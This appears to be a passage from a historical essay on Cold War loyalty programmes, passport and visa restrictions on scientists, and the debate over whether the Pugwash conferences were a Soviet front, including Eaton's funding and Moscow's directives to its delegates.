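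Evidence of disloyalty could include "sympathetic association" with any organisation on the Attorney General's list of subversive groups, so an employee might have to explain his links to a group he had never joined. At first the department needed reasonable grounds to believe he was disloyal. Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (1951) changed the test to "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved". A board that thought an employee was probably loyal, but could not be sure, could now dismiss him, although it would normally have kept him under the earlier test.

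Many physicists worked for universities and never came before a loyalty board, but they needed a security clearance to see classified information. Officials could refuse a clearance if they thought it unsafe to trust someone with secrets, even without finding him disloyal. David Lilienthal, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in his diary about what investigators solemnly reported as "derogatory information". One example was a belief in the international control of atomic energy, which the American government itself had proposed to the United Nations in 1946.

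Congressional committees could summon witnesses, publish accusations and start contempt proceedings against people who refused to answer, but they could not dismiss anyone or withdraw a clearance. Truman's order required investigators to consult the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, so an accusation that the committee had never proved could still reach a loyalty board.

Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, became a target of the House committee in 1948. According to *Immunology and Culture*, a history by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI), a subcommittee emphasised his membership in the American-Soviet Science Society. The society had promoted scientific cooperation between the wartime allies, but the committee now considered it a communist front. The AAI's council protested on 15 March, as did four other biological societies.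 The accusation was ominous for anyone planning a group like Pugwash, because the society's purpose was contact with Soviet scientists.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing before a board chaired by Gordon Gray. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Wang's book in *Physics World*, calls the proceedings a "humiliating show trial". In July 1954 *Physics Today* carried a protest that the board's majority had in effect demanded "subservience to an official viewpoint as a proof of trustworthiness". Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos supported him publicly. A scientist could conclude from the case that advising against a weapon might later count against him, even if he had given the advice in secret and at the government's request.

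### Passports and visas

For most of American history, citizens could leave the country without a passport. Congress made passports compulsory in wartime, and in 1952 it extended the requirement to any national emergency proclaimed by the President. Truman had proclaimed an emergency in 1950, during the Korean War, and it was still in force in 1958.

Ruth Shipley, head of the State Department's Passport Division since 1928, usually decided who could get a passport. *Do Americans Have a Right to Know About the World*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says she had almost unlimited discretion and reports that her division refused passports to hundreds of Americans. Others never applied because they feared her questions.

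In August 1952 the State Department issued rules for these passport refusals. Shipley's office was to refuse members of the Communist Party, people who supported the communist movement under its direction, and anyone the office had reason to believe was going abroad to advance the movement. Officials could demand a sworn statement about Party membership and stop considering the application if the applicant didn't provide one. Applicants could appeal to a Board of Passport Appeals made up of State Department officers. The board read confidential files that applicants could not see, although its rules required it to take into account that they could not answer them.

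The Internal Security Act of 1950 and the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, both sponsored by Senator Pat McCarran, barred foreigners with communist views or affiliations from entering the United States unless the Attorney General granted a waiver. The Knight essay reports that most applicants eventually received one, but often after long delays. It estimates that in the early 1950s about half the foreign scientists who tried to enter the country for professional meetings were delayed or refused.

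Officials also turned away scientists who were not communists. A correspondent complained in *Physics Today* that consuls refused people who had joined a front organisation to oppose the communists in it (*Visas for Visiting Scientists*, 1952). *Time*, in its *Science* section, quoted the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, whom the United States had refused a visa despite his important part in its atomic bomb project. In May 1954 the British Nobel laureate Paul Dirac said that his application to visit Princeton had been "turned down flat" (*Physics Today*, *Dirac denied visa*). The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* identified 26 well-known scientists whom the United States had turned away, according to JTA (*Leading U.S. Scientists Assail McCarran Immigration Act*, 1952).

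Consuls had good reason to be cautious, since a consul who admitted a spy might lose his job, while one who refused a harmless chemist risked at most a letter of complaint. Conference organisers soon began to avoid the United States. The International Congress of Genetics passed a resolution against meeting in countries that excluded scientists for their politics, which *Time* interpreted as aimed at America. Four international conferences planned for the United States in 1955 moved abroad.

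### Linus Pauling

Pauling's politics were well known before the State Department refused him a passport. Oregon State University's chronology *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)* records that in 1950 he spoke against the hydrogen bomb at Carnegie Hall and spent more than two hours telling a California senate committee why he objected to loyalty oaths. He also raised money for the defence of Sidney Weinbaum, who was convicted of perjury for denying that he had been a communist. In 1951 the Public Health Service refused on "loyalty grounds" to give Pauling the $40,000 he had requested for research on blood and proteins. That autumn, chemists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences attacked his theory of chemical bonds as "hostile to the Marxist view".

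In January 1952 Pauling applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on 1 May about his work on proteins. Shipley refused in February, because the journey "would not be in the best interests of the United States". Albert Einstein and Senator Wayne Morse protested. On his fourth attempt, too late for the meeting, Pauling obtained a limited passport for England and France, and he spent six weeks there in July and August. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, *Linus Pauling*, he recalled that officials had also told him his anti-communist statements weren't strong enough.

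The next dispute was about India. The Oregon chronology is probably mistaken in placing Pauling there for six weeks in late 1953. In June 1954 Pauling (1954) wrote to the Secretary of State to correct the record of his 1953 application. Shipley had written in January that he had been unable to answer the allegations against him before his sailing date, and Pauling disputed her account. In July the department refused him a passport again, although the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had invited him to the dedication of a research institute. It refused once more on 1 October. Then the Nobel Committee awarded him the chemistry prize, and he received a passport in time to collect the prize in Stockholm on 10 December. Richard Strout's *Win a Prize -- Get a Passport* (1955) covered the affair in the *New Republic*.

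Pauling's politics had not changed in the weeks between the last refusal and the approval of his passport, but refusing him had become much more embarrassing because his absence from the Nobel ceremony in Stockholm would have drawn worldwide attention. Officials may have believed he was a risk, but they evidently did not think the risk justified that much embarrassment. A less famous chemist with the same opinions would probably have been denied a passport.

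In January 1958 Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, signed by 9,235 scientists, including 37 Nobel laureates. About two in five signatories (3,769) came from communist countries, and 2,875 were American. In 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee demanded the names of those who had helped him organise the petition. He refused, and the subcommittee ordered him to appear on 15 September, when it would consider contempt proceedings. Russell, who had signed the petition, wrote to him that almost any honourable man would think it dishonourable to answer.

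The senators had some reason to ask who had helped Pauling collect signatures, because readers should have been less impressed by their number if a communist party had secretly gathered them. But the helpers' names could not show whether fallout was dangerous or a test ban was wise. Naming the helpers would also have exposed them, most without the protection of a Nobel Prize, to the investigations that Pauling had been through.

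### When association is evidence

Guilt by association means inferring that a person shares someone else's guilt or aims because the two are connected. A connection does not prove this, since spies have innocent friends, but it can be evidence if such connections are more common among guilty people than among innocent ones.

Suppose that one physicist in 1,000 is a spy, that he once belonged to a left-wing group, and that 200 of the other 999 did too. Learning that a physicist belonged to the group raises the chance that he is a spy fivefold, from 0.1 to about 0.5 per cent, but 200 of the 201 members are innocent. An official might reasonably look more closely at all 201 before letting any of them see bomb designs, but he could not reasonably treat each one as a spy.

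An association is stronger evidence when few innocent people have it and when it is connected to the suspected offence. Close friendship with a spy is stronger evidence than membership of a large wartime society, and knowingly helping the spy is much stronger evidence than friendship. A connection counts for less if it has an innocent explanation, such as living next door.

The case of Weldon Bruce Dayton shows how hard this can be. Dayton was a physicist who applied in March 1954 to take up a research job in Bombay. The State Department's findings, which the U.S. Supreme Court printed with *Dayton v. Dulles* (1958), rested largely on three connections:

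- During the war he had chaired the Science for Victory Committee at the University of California. Confidential reports described it as a communist front for propaganda and espionage.
- Alfred Sarant, whom the reports connected to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, had lived in Dayton's house for eight months and then next door. The ring had allegedly microfilmed secret documents in Sarant's New York flat.
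- Bernard Peters, who had arranged the job in Bombay, was a long-standing friend and a suspected communist agent.

The committee is weak evidence, because many people joined such groups during the war. Dayton's connection with Sarant is much stronger evidence. Three apparently disinterested witnesses contradicted Dayton's claim that he had never been in the New York building, and officials could fairly count this against him. Yet Dayton, as Sarant's neighbour and friend, might have visited the building without knowing about any microfilm. Sarant had also left for Mexico in 1950 with Dayton's wife, so the two men were not simply comrades. The Secretary of State nevertheless concluded that Dayton was going to India to advance the communist movement. The department said it had told Dayton the substance of the confidential reports, but he could not read them or question the informants, so he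 could do little to contest what they claimed about his friends.

The danger of espionage was real. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, and the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage. Officials also had reason to act on evidence they couldn't use in court, because spies try not to leave proof that would convince a jury, and an agency that names an informant in public can't use him again. Congressmen had made a similar argument for passport controls in 1918, when they worried about German agents who couldn't be prosecuted on the known facts. This is a strong argument for caution about clearances, because one spy like Fuchs can do enormous damage, but a weaker one for stopping a chemist from discussing proteins in London, since someone with secrets could also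 pass them on at home, as the Rosenberg ring had done.

### Kent v. Dulles

Rockwell Kent, an artist, wanted to visit England and attend a Helsinki meeting of the World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed organisation. The Passport Office told him that he was a communist and had followed the Party line for years, and he refused to give a sworn statement about Party membership. On 16 June 1958, eleven months after the first Pugwash conference, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kent v. Dulles* ended the State Department's power to refuse passports on these grounds.

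The justices ruled for Kent by five votes to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects. He said that when Congress gave the Secretary of State discretion over passports, officials had refused them mostly to people who did not owe allegiance to the United States or who were breaking the law. He concluded that Congress had never clearly authorised the Secretary to refuse people for their beliefs or associations. The four dissenters replied that the department had refused passports to communists in peacetime since soon after the Russian Revolution, and that Congress had accepted this practice in 1952. The Knight essay partly agrees with the dissenters, calling Douglas's history selective and not entirely accurate.

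Dayton won his case on the same day for the same reason. The ruling was narrow, because the majority did not decide whether Congress could expressly authorize such refusals, what the government could do in wartime, or whether it was fair to use secret evidence against an applicant.

Congress had already passed one such law. The 1950 act made it a crime for members of a registered communist organisation to apply for a passport, but the ban had not yet taken effect in 1958. The State Department used it in 1962 to revoke the passports of Party leaders, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1964. Officials could also still forbid travel to whole countries. In 1959 they refused Douglas himself a passport for China, where he wanted to write about mountain climbing. The *Kent* ruling also did not help foreigners who needed visas or Americans who needed clearances.

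### Who could come to Pugwash

The first two conferences took place in Canada. Americans could ordinarily enter the country without a passport, and foreign participants didn't need an American visa. The choice of Canada was mostly luck, since Eaton's money had determined the location of the first conference. Pauling attended the second, in the spring of 1958. By the time of the Austrian conference that September, the State Department could no longer refuse passports to Americans because of their politics.

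Visas remained a problem. Michel Magat, a French scientist, was invited to a radiation conference in Vermont in 1958, but American officials delayed his visa until it was too late to travel, the historian Paul Rubinson writes in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020). Magat suspected the delay was due to an earlier refusal in 1952 over what he called his "pacifist activities". He asked Rabinowitch whether it would be "proper" to hold Pugwash conferences in the United States if people like him could not attend. Pugwash first met there in 1961 and did not return until 1970.

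It is much harder to say who stayed away out of fear. Rubinson reports that of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who answered a survey by Rabinowitch, 13 opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. When Rotblat asked British scientists why so few had answered his own questionnaire, about 17.5 per cent said they did not want to be involved in anything political, and 18 per cent said they had mislaid the form. Neither survey measured the effect of the loyalty programme. British scientists were not subject to it, and an American who feared investigation had little reason to say so in a letter to Pugwash.

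The Pugwash organisers had a strong reason to want Americans with standing in the establishment. Eaton, Pauling and Joliot-Curie had all been accused of communist sympathies, and Rubinson suggests that this may have led scientists and the public to expect the worst of Pugwash. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who attended the second conference, was a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, so calling him a communist would have implied that the White House took advice from one. Unlike Pauling, he could also report directly to the President.

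American insiders like Wiesner could do the most for Pugwash's reputation, but they took a considerable risk by attending because they could lose their clearances and government posts. Despite their presence, Senate investigators in 1961 portrayed the American participants as dupes of the Soviet Union.

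## Was Pugwash a Soviet front?

The Senate investigators who called American Pugwashites dupes believed that Moscow was directing the conferences. If they were right, Pugwash was a front organisation: a body that presents itself as independent while a party or state controls it and uses it for its own ends. An outsider can look for a front by asking five questions:

- Who founded it?
- Who pays for it?
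- Who picks its leaders?
- Who decides what it says in public?
- Does it ever criticise its supposed patron?

An organisation's founders are fairly weak evidence of whether it is a front, because it can outgrow them. Its funding is stronger evidence if the donor can withdraw the money and nobody else would replace it. Who chooses the leaders and who decides the public line bear directly on control, but outsiders seldom see how those decisions are made. They can read what the organisation publishes. An independent group may agree with a government for years, but it would be odd if it never disagreed, especially when the government reversed its own policy.

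### The World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers

The World Peace Council grew out of peace congresses that communists and their allies organised in 1949. Its first president, Joliot-Curie, belonged to the French Communist Party, and most of its money came from the Soviet Union and its allies. In 1950 it promoted the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons, when the United States had far more of them than the Soviet Union. During the Korean War it publicised the accusation that American forces were using germ warfare. It very rarely criticised Soviet policy. By these tests it was a Soviet front, although many people signed its petition simply because they feared nuclear war.

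In 1951 the House Committee on Un-American Activities published its *Report on the Communist "Peace" Offensive*, subtitled "A Campaign To Disarm and Defeat the United States". After that, any group that campaigned for peace could expect some Americans to suspect it of the same purpose.

The World Federation of Scientific Workers is a harder case. A British union of scientists led its founding in London in 1946, before the Cold War had properly begun. But Joliot-Curie was its president too, other communists held senior positions, and it usually took a line on nuclear weapons that suited Moscow. According to Sachse, it also helped keep Khrushchev informed about Pugwash. Although Moscow did not create the Federation, the two were close enough allies that Western officials had reason to distrust it.

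### Russell and Joliot-Curie

Russell was an unlikely partner for Joliot-Curie. He had attacked Bolshevism in print after visiting Russia in 1920, and in the late 1940s he had spoken in favour of threatening the Soviet Union with war while only America had the bomb. But he wanted signatures from the left as well as the right, so he needed a prominent communist like Joliot-Curie.

The signatories published the manifesto with notes recording their objections, which they would hardly have needed if they were all following a single party line. The text asked people to renounce war, and Joliot-Curie wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States". He also insisted that any limits on national sovereignty should be agreed by all and in the interests of all. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist who had worked in the Soviet Union and turned against communism, recorded the reservation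 that reductions in armaments must be balanced.

Joliot-Curie signed the manifesto and, according to Sachse, added its call for a conference of scientists. A leading communist therefore helped to found Pugwash, and the organisers knew how this would look in the West.

The organisers took several steps to keep Pugwash separate. It had no organisational ties to either of Joliot-Curie's organisations, and he never sat on its Continuing Committee. When humanist and peace organisations proposed a joint programme, the committee offered only to exchange a few delegates. It also invited Western scientists of varied political views and, at least at first, used the word "peace" cautiously.

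The physicist Eric Burhop, who was active in the World Federation of Scientific Workers, came to the first conference but agreed with Russell and Rotblat that he would not count as an official participant. This made the meeting look more politically moderate than it was. It also explains why histories usually list 22 participants when 23 people took part.

Leaving Burhop off the list may have protected the conference in 1957, but it was a risky way to gain trust, because an investigator who discovered the omission could have asked who else was missing. Pugwash and the Federation also shared people, even though they were separate organisations. Cecil Powell, an original member of the Continuing Committee, later became president of the Federation.

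### Cyrus Eaton's money

Eaton caused the organisers more trouble than Joliot-Curie did. He was an American capitalist with interests in coal, steel and railways, and he had turned his house in Pugwash into a retreat called Thinkers' Lodge, where scholars and public figures began meeting in the summer of 1955. Within days of the manifesto's publication, he wrote to Russell offering to pay for a conference if it was held there. Russell and his colleagues did not want money with conditions, and they also declined an offer from the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo. They accepted Eaton's offer only after their plans for India collapsed.

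Sachse shows how much the organisers came to rely on Eaton. He alone funded the first two conferences. For the third, in Austria, about a dozen donors gave $24,000 towards the Americans' travel, including $10,000 from Eaton. His assistant Betty Royon ran the secretariat. At the second conference she and Patricia Lindop, a young British radiobiologist, processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes, and in 1959 only Royon's office in Cleveland could send a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The organisers did without Eaton's money and staff at a small conference near Vienna in June 1959. Rotblat thought it was less effective than the earlier ones, probably because of a "lack of proper organization", and two months later they returned to Eaton's lodge.

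Nobody has shown that any of this money came from Moscow, but Eaton's public friendship with Khrushchev was a problem. Sachse argues that Khrushchev valued him partly because a rich American sponsor should have dispelled the suspicion that Pugwash was a communist front. In the United States, Eaton increased that suspicion instead. In a television interview in May 1958, he compared surveillance of Americans by the FBI and other agencies to the Gestapo's. Two years later Khrushchev broke up a summit in Paris over an American spy flight, then waited at the airport for Eaton's delayed plane. He gave Eaton's wife a bouquet and chatted with the couple in front of the cameras for 20 minutes. In July 1960 Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize at Pugwash itself, and Skobeltsyn, a member of the Continuing Committee, came from Moscow to give a speech.

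The committee had discussed Eaton for much of a three-day meeting that June. Its members disliked being identified with him, but they were even more afraid of making an enemy of a man with such influence in the press. Topchiev said they had to invite him to the Moscow conference. To make Pugwash look less pro-Soviet, they agreed to replace Royon as secretary. Her successor was to be Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet group's interpreter, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man, though the Western members may not have known this.

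The break with Eaton came in September 1960, after a news agency quoted him as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch, the geneticist Bentley Glass and the chemist Harrison Brown replied with the public letter that ended their cooperation with him. They denied that he had initiated the conferences or decided what they discussed, and said he could attend in future only as a guest. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reprinted the letter from the *Washington Post* of 24 September, and the reprint confirms that the letter appeared in 1960, not 1959.

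Sachse attributes the timing mainly to American anti-communism during a presidential election. Two weeks earlier, Wiesner had told the committee that American scientists were afraid to go to Moscow because "they might be attacked at home". He expected to have influence if Kennedy won and did not want to waste the chance. The letter was a way to protect the conference and its American participants until after the election.

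Fear of attack explains only part of the quarrel. Eaton had a considered programme of his own, though he is easy to dismiss as a naive publicity seeker. He thought that writers, philosophers, educators and businessmen could contribute as much to peace as physicists, and he held meetings on the Middle East and the humanities as well as on the bomb. He regarded the scientists' conferences as part of this programme, but the scientists wanted meetings of scientists that would produce modest, mostly technical statements.

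In September 1959 Eaton urged the committee by telegram to endorse Khrushchev's new proposal for universal disarmament. Rabinowitch refused. He thought Pugwash could keep scientists from both blocs together only if it took no side on such proposals, and he did not believe immediate disarmament was possible.

Both explanations are probably right. Rabinowitch had been complaining about Eaton's publicity since November 1957, long before the election, but the election made the problem urgent. The refusal is also useful evidence against the charge that Pugwash was a front, because its most important donor had asked it to support the Soviet leader.

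In June 1960 the committee also decided to have a history written to correct the impression that Eaton had founded Pugwash. Rotblat's first history followed in 1962. He had organised the conferences and knew them well, but he also had a reason to play down Eaton's part.

### What replaced it

The money was hard to replace. In *American Scientists in “Communist Conclaves”*, Rubinson reconstructs the American group's finances from the papers of Bernard Feld, a physicist who led the group and raised its funds. In September 1962 the group had $35,805, mostly from foundations. In 1963 it approached about 30 foundations, and Feld listed 15 of them as "flops". By the mid-1960s the Ford Foundation was a major supporter, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

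American foundations had political concerns too. In 1960 the Ford Foundation's representatives told the American group that it would have to replace its leaders, meaning Rabinowitch, with more "reliable" people such as the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The group made no changes, but Ford still paid for the 1961 conferences in Vermont. In 1965 British officials learned that the State Department had considered cutting off funds if the meetings continued to produce anti-Western statements. By then Pugwash depended less on Eaton, an eccentric friend of Khrushchev, and more on the American establishment, although no single donor seems to have had as much power over it as he once had.

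The break with Eaton was also less complete than the 1960 letter suggested. The group's 1962 accounts include $1,200 from him. In 1967 John Voss, who worked with Feld on fundraising, wondered whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables", then asked Eaton for $10,000.

Soviet money reached Pugwash as the Soviet group's contribution to the central office in London. Rubinson found that the Soviet Academy of Sciences provided $3,000 in Western currency and a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not use. The Americans sent $3,900 in 1964. The Soviet contribution was small for a patron that wanted to control Pugwash through its finances.

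In February 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly funded many student, academic and cultural organisations, and Feld began to worry that Pugwash might look like an American front. He assured his colleagues that the foundations the CIA had used were among those that had turned Pugwash down. He joked that the agency must have thought them "either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support". Rabinowitch was less certain. He recalled that the group might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, which had passed on CIA money, though perhaps only after making that grant. Pauling claimed that Pugwash had taken $100,000 from the CIA in 1961, but had no evidence.

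Rubinson finds that the American leaders took the question of CIA funding much more seriously than accusations of communist influence, even though those accusations had hurt them badly in Washington. Most of them knew they weren't communists, but they could have received a secret CIA grant without knowing it, and its discovery might have ended their usefulness to European and Soviet colleagues.

### The accusers' evidence

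On 28 May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee released a 139-page staff analysis of the Pugwash conferences. Senator Thomas Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, was the main promoter of the analysis. Later that year the FAS newsletter printed the document's 15 conclusions.

Several of the staff's conclusions were more or less true. They noted that one of the founders was a leading French communist, that the Soviet Academy of Sciences had chosen the Soviet delegates, and that Eaton, whose money had made the conferences possible, openly sympathized with Soviet policy. They also complained that the Soviet delegates were disciplined and had much more political and diplomatic experience than the Americans, who came as individuals. That was a reasonable worry about any negotiation between the two groups.

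The most important conclusion, that the conferences served a Soviet plan to discredit American nuclear policy, rested on poor evidence. According to Rubinson, Dodd's sources were only favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Praise in a communist newspaper shows that communists liked the conferences, but it does not show that they ran them.

The staff also emphasised secrecy, pointing out that Khrushchev had received the full proceedings although nobody had published them in the United States. Sachse offers a simpler explanation: Royon's office sent the proceedings to heads of government in general. The staff also thought the American participants did not understand how the Communist Party controlled Soviet science. This may have been true of some, but Rabinowitch, the main American organiser, was a Russian émigré who had opposed Eaton's pro-Soviet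 campaigning for years.

A fairer complaint was that the Soviet delegates had pressed for unanimous statements, although the staff conceded that this might not be true of the 1960 Moscow conference. Some Americans noticed the same thing. The physicist Alvin Weinberg later reminded Feld of a conference where the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint" and insisted on their own wording.

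Dodd worked to publicise his report. In a letter summarised in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's papers at McMaster University, Eaton described Dodd attacking Pugwash on Cleveland television in June 1961. Dodd called the Soviet scientists political tools of an international conspiracy and said that Americans who met them had been deceived. According to another entry, he obtained permission in September to print 6,000 more copies of the report. Royon warned Russell that people would go on accepting it unless somebody from Pugwash answered it.

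The American group mostly ignored the attack, which at first seemed sensible because scientists close to President Kennedy continued to attend. But senators opposed to the test ban treaty revived the charges in 1963, accusing Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow. In 1964 a State Department official advised President Lyndon Johnson's staff against sending greetings to a conference, because of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson could find no remarks about Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964, so the report could evidently damage Pugwash just because officials thought someone might repeat it.

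The accusations continued for decades. The staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee produced a second analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), on Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. Duane Thorin attacked Pugwash in a 1965 book, *The Pugwash Movement and U.S. Arms Policy*. In 1980 the House intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using the conferences to spread propaganda.

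Rotblat conceded part of this. In his 1998 lecture on Russell, he said that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but that most were genuine scientists and behaved accordingly. He had known these people for decades and was better placed to judge them than Dodd's staff. But even genuine scientists were not necessarily politically free, and Soviet delegates travelled with written directives from Moscow. Rotblat's reply is a good answer to the claim that the delegates were all propagandists, but their government could still have been using them.

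### The Foreign Office

The British government at first regarded the conferences as "communist front gatherings", and in 1959 it was still unsure about them. It then asked John Cockcroft, a physicist at Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, to choose good scientists with dependable politics for the Moscow conference. Sachse writes that the Foreign Office was afterwards so convinced of the benefits that it backed the two conferences held in England in 1962 and tried to influence who went and what they said.

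Rubinson's evidence suggests that British officials, who had once wanted to avoid Pugwash as a front, later wanted to use it to promote their own arguments, though they still did not trust it. Before the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, the Foreign Office asked who the American delegates would be and whether Washington planned to plant official views there. Rubinson concludes that both governments still regarded Pugwash as a communist mouthpiece and hoped to turn it into a Western one. In 1965 the Foreign Office agreed with the State Department that Pugwash should now become more scientific and less political.

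### Controlled, used or biased?

Critics often failed to distinguish between three charges: that Moscow controlled Pugwash, that Moscow used it, and that Pugwash was biased towards Moscow. A government can use a meeting it doesn't control, and people can favour a government that has never tried to influence them.

The evidence is against Soviet control of Pugwash. From 1958 only three of the nine members of the Continuing Committee were Soviet. When the committee surveyed scientists, most Soviet respondents wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion, but the committee gave priority to small private ones. It also refused to join Moscow's disarmament congress or endorse Khrushchev's disarmament plan. The Soviet members did get their way on some matters, such as keeping the name Pugwash and getting Eaton invited to Moscow, but a minority ordinarily wins some concessions when the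 other members need it to stay. Moscow closely controlled its own delegation, and Dodd's staff wrongly treated this as control of the whole organisation.

Moscow used Pugwash, or at least tried to. Khrushchev used Eaton's connection with it in his contest with Washington for world opinion, and Soviet delegates used the sessions to denounce American policy. In 1967 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, recognised that American participants saw one-sided statements as "bacon" for the Soviets to take home. Feld had defended this arrangement in 1964, calling a little Soviet propaganda "a small price to pay" for discussions with influential scientists from Eastern Europe. Western governments also used the conferences. The State Department avoided sending an official representative so that it could disown a bad result, but it quietly briefed the Americans who went.

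Bias is harder to judge, but the critics had a better case in the later 1960s than in 1961. After the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, the Continuing Committee announced that a working group had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for NATO allies to share a nuclear fleet. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, called the result "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Glass replied that many Americans disliked the plan too, and Washington soon dropped it. But Thompson made a similar complaint about the next conference, in Venice, and a later statement from Nice called for the complete withdrawal of American forces from Vietnam. Individual participants could be more even-handed, as Doty was in 1968 when he advised, "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia."

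The statements could have leaned towards Moscow even if the Western scientists were impartial. Americans were free to criticise their own government, and by the late 1960s many wanted to, while Soviet participants could not safely criticise theirs. If a statement needed the support of both groups, criticism of American policy could get into the final text much more easily than criticism of Soviet policy. The statements are therefore poor evidence of what Western participants believed, but an official in Washington who read several of them would understandably have concluded that Pugwash was on the Soviet side.

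Some supporters of Pugwash worried about its reputation. In September 1967 Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell University, warned the American leaders that Pugwash could lose "all of its value to everybody" if people came to know it only as a communist front. He blamed the Soviet delegates' habit of using the conferences for propaganda. He proposed speaking frankly to them before the next conference and confining the polemics to a plenary session, so that the working groups could concentrate on their papers.

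## State-selected delegates and the rule of individual capacity

Everyone at a Pugwash conference was supposed to attend in an individual capacity. Scientific Russia, a Russian science news site, describes this as one of Pugwash's earliest traditions, with the organisers inviting each person by name and nobody claiming to represent a country. A Soviet physicist's remark about nuclear testing was evidence of what he thought if the rule held, but mainly of what his government wanted Western scientists to hear if it had chosen him and told him what to say.

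Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian-born American physicist who took part in Pugwash, thought the rule did not hold. He wrote in his 1991 memoirs that Soviet delegates always defended their government's positions, whereas Western scientists were free to give their own views. He still valued the meetings because the Soviet delegates were close to policymakers in Moscow. *Party, Peers, Publicity*, the historian Fabian Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse's 2020 book, begins with Weisskopf's judgement. The Soviet Pugwash group's own records, which Lüscher used, support much of it.

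### Who chose the Soviet delegates

The Soviet Academy of Sciences ran the country's participation in Pugwash, but the Communist Party's Central Committee had to approve the delegates. The Party was involved before the first conference. In 1955 Russell sent a draft of his manifesto to one Soviet scientist, Skobeltsyn, who replied with cautious favour but asked for a meeting to edit the text. The Central Committee's Presidium, the Party's highest body, approved his reply. Russell published the manifesto without the meeting, and no Soviet scientist signed it.

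Russell invited the physicist Pyotr Kapitza and the biologist Nikolai Nuzhdin to the 1957 conference. Doubravka Olšáková, in another chapter of the same book, writes that Moscow stopped both from going and sent others. Kapitza was famous abroad and had a record of independence. *Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) recounts that he lost his post under Stalin after criticising Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who supervised the Soviet bomb project. He got his institute back after Beria's death, but until 1965 he could travel only to socialist countries.

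The Presidium approved four people for Nova Scotia:

- Alexander Topchiev, who led the group, was a chemist and had belonged to the Party since 1932. He had been deputy minister for higher education and was now the Academy's chief scientific secretary. He often acted as the link between the leaders of the Party and those of the Academy.
- Dmitri Skobeltsyn was an experimental physicist.
- Alexander Kuzin was a biophysicist who had travelled with Topchiev to a disarmament conference in London in 1955.
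- Vladimir Pavlichenko came as a translator and as Topchiev's aide.

Scientific Russia gives Pavlichenko a senior administrative title at the Academy and lists him as a participant. This probably explains why some histories count four Soviet scientists at the first conference and others three.

Lüscher, like Sachse, links Pavlichenko to the KGB, and says he monitored the meeting for it. Lüscher cites two earlier studies, by Bernd Kubbig and Lawrence Wittner, rather than a KGB file. The claim is plausible, since Spencer writes that an "interpreter" always accompanied Soviet participants, openly monitored what they said and sometimes changed it. But repetition by several historians does not independently confirm the claim, and Pavlichenko's exact duties remain unclear.

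The state-selected delegates Skobeltsyn and Kuzin were real scientists, and Topchiev had trained as one, so the delegates' credentials were a less serious problem than the absence of other Soviet scientists. The Continuing Committee could decide whom to invite, but it couldn't make Moscow send anybody. Rotblat once told Spencer that the Soviet physicists Lev Artsimovich, Kapitza and Andrei Sakharov were especially bold in speaking their minds. Of the three, only Artsimovich attended regularly in the early years. Kapitza attended only one conference in the first decade, and Sakharov could not attend any until Mikhail Gorbachev released him from internal exile in 1986.

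### Twelve pages of directives

Before the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, the Academy's Presidium gave the Soviet delegation twelve pages of directives covering almost every subject likely to come up. Lüscher treats them as the Party's instructions, and notes that Soviet scientists were routinely briefed before international conferences.

The delegates' main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight for the ban of atomic and hydrogen weapons". They were to open with a statement on the state of disarmament talks, then present proposals as their own. They were also to mention Sputnik, which the Soviet Union had launched six months earlier, and say that humanity now had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. Listeners would have known that a rocket able to launch a satellite could in theory carry a bomb to America.

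The Academy also gave instructions on scientific questions. The delegates were to argue that nuclear materials and installations for peaceful uses did not endanger public health, and to blame the biological dangers of radiation on weapons alone. In 1958 researchers had only begun to study the effects of low doses, and Kuzin, as a biophysicist, was qualified to form his own opinion. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for weapons, and the government had kept the accident secret. Because Mayak served the weapons program, the instruction did not strictly contradict what had happened there, and the delegates may not have known about it. But the Academy had told them what to say on a technical question, the kind on which Pugwash most wanted outsiders to trust its participants.

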